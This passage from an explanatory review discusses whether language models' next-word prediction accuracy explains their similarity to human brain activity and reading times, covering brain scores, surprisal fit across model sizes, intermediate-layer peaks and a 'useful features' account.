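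The method also depends on a linear relation between prediction and brain score. In their data the correlation was 0.61, so prediction accounted for only about 37 per cent of the variance, and the subtraction may not fully remove its effect.

A simpler comparison from the same experiment avoids that assumption. The further-trained model predicted words better with scrambled input than the original model did with normal input, yet its brain score was lower. Further training had probably taught it which words are common in the story, and this helps prediction even when the words are in the wrong order. A model can therefore be better at predicting the next word and still have a lower brain score, at least when its input differs from what the person read.

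In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind* (Merlin and Toneva, 2026), the same researchers lowered brain scores directly. They added a component to BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.2 1B that learned to predict fMRI recordings from the model's activations. They then trained each model to make this component fail while preserving the model's ability to predict words. Control models trained the same way, but with the brain images in shuffled order, kept their brain scores largely intact.

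In the successful cases, the altered models had clearly lower brain scores than the controls but did not differ significantly in word prediction. They also did worse on more than 200 linguistic tests, especially tests of syntax and meaning. The training evidently removed information that was useful for representing language but that the models did not need to predict words in these stories.

The separation partly results from the design, because the researchers kept only the cases in which it had worked (six of the eight participants for BERT and the *Harry Potter* recordings). The researchers also measured brain scores only from each model's last block, so the information could have survived in earlier layers. The effect on the linguistic tests was inconsistent for GPT-2. Still, the experiment shows that two models can predict words about equally well yet have quite different brain scores.

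### Why surprisal can fit worse while activations fit better

Researchers can also compare a model's output with human data through surprisal. Lin and colleagues cite several studies in which surprisal from more accurate models predicted reading times and brain activity less well. This suggests that better prediction does not make models more human-like in every respect.

In *Why Does Surprisal from Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit?*, Oh and Schuler (2023) reported that surprisal from larger models predicts reading times less well. In another paper that year, they found that surprisal predicts reading times best after about 2 billion tokens of training. AlKhamissi and colleagues saw the correlation between brain scores and reading-time fit fade at about the same point in training, and in their larger models it later became negative. Lin and Schuler (2026) found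 that surprisal also predicted fMRI data less well as models became more accurate.

Activations often show the opposite trend, and the reason lies in how a model calculates surprisal. Let *h* be the final-layer activations at the token before the word *w*, and let *u_w* be the model's output weights for *w*. Then, leaving out details of scaling,

$$s(w) = \log \sum_{v} e^{u_v \cdot h} - u_w \cdot h$$

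where the sum runs over every token *v* in the vocabulary. This compresses thousands of activations into one number, using weights that serve prediction. A regression on the activations themselves can replace those weights with its own.

The earlier example of a repeated name that the reader has forgotten shows the difference in numbers. Suppose the name is Kowalski:

| Word | Reader's effort | Small model's surprisal | Large model's surprisal |
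|---|---|---|---|
| the | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Kowalski | 5 | 6 | 1 |
| drifted | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| bank | 3 | 4 | 2.5 |

The large model predicts much better, with an average surprisal of 1.75 against 3.75 for the small model. But its surprisal has a correlation of only 0.37 with the reader's effort, compared with 0.97 for the small model. Rescaling the large model's surprisal can't fix this, because its value for "Kowalski" is too low relative to the others. The large model's activations may also represent that the word is an uncommon surname, and a regression can give that information enough weight to predict the reader's difficulty.

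The number of features probably also explains part of the contrast, since surprisal is a single predictor whatever the size of the model. Surprisal is therefore a fairer way to compare models of different sizes, though it tests only their final predictions rather than everything they represent.

Kuribayashi and colleagues (2025) calculated surprisal from intermediate layers with the logit lens, a technique that applies the model's output weights to an earlier layer as if it were the last. Surprisal from these layers fitted human data better than surprisal from the final layer. The poor fit of large models may therefore come mainly from their final predictions, and earlier stages of processing may still resemble human expectations.

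Choosing an intermediate layer may improve a large model's fit simply by making it a worse predictor, more like a small model, because intermediate layers usually predict the next token less accurately. Deeper models also offer more layers to choose from, and so more chances to find a good fit. Either way, the better fit comes from layers other than the one that produces the model's prediction, which counts somewhat against the idea that accuracy is what makes a model human-like.

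### Useful features as an alternative explanation

Antonello and Huth (2024), in *Predictive Coding or Just Feature Discovery?*, proposed that models resemble the brain because prediction forces them to learn features useful for many purposes. For example, representing "keys" as plural helps a model predict the word after "the keys to the cabinet". A listener needs the same information to understand the sentence, whether or not they are predicting anything. Accuracy and brain score would then rise together because both depend on how many such features a model has learned.

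This account also explains why next-token accuracy and brain similarity do not always rise together. Once a model represents most of the features that a brain recording can detect, it can still improve at prediction by learning rare facts and phrases, but these add little to its brain score. Training on another task could also add features that raise the brain score without improving prediction. Merlin and Toneva cite Aw and Toneva (2023), who trained models to summarise stories. The models' brain scores rose, but their next-word prediction did not improve.

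Antonello and Huth found that the layers of a language model that were best at predicting the next word were worse at predicting brain activity than other layers in the same model. They use this to support their account, since those layers should also match the brain best if shared prediction were the reason for the similarity. Schrimpf and colleagues had also found that intermediate layers scored significantly higher than the output layer, and in the MEG data the best match came about 60 per cent of the way through the models.

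Cheng and Antonello (2024) connected this peak to two phases of processing. According to the summary by López-Cardona and colleagues, the intermediate layers build representations that combine the meanings of words and vary in more independent directions, and the later layers turn these into a prediction. This would explain why the brain score falls towards the output even as the activations become more useful for choosing the next token.

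However, the larger number of directions could explain part of the middle-layer peak. All the layers of a model usually have the same width, but a layer whose activations vary in more independent directions effectively gives the regression more predictors. The usual controls for width do not remove this effect. Reducing every layer to the same number of components would help, though it might also discard some of the information that makes the middle layers different.

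The peak also does not rule out prediction in the brain. A language model's last layer is used to predict specific tokens from a set of tens of thousands, some of them fragments of words, while a listener may anticipate something less exact, such as the general meaning of what comes next. Caucheteux, Gramfort and King (2023), in *Evidence of a predictive coding hierarchy in the human brain*, analysed fMRI recordings of 304 people listening to stories. They found that adding predictions over several timescales to language-model activations improved the match with brain activity.

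Evidence of this kind is open to the earlier objection that dependencies between neighbouring words can look like anticipation. Antonello (2026) makes this point in *Does the brain really know what word is coming next?*, a commentary on the MEG study that raised it. The features account is compatible with the evidence whether or not the brain predicts upcoming words, since in both cases it would need to represent what words mean and how they fit together.
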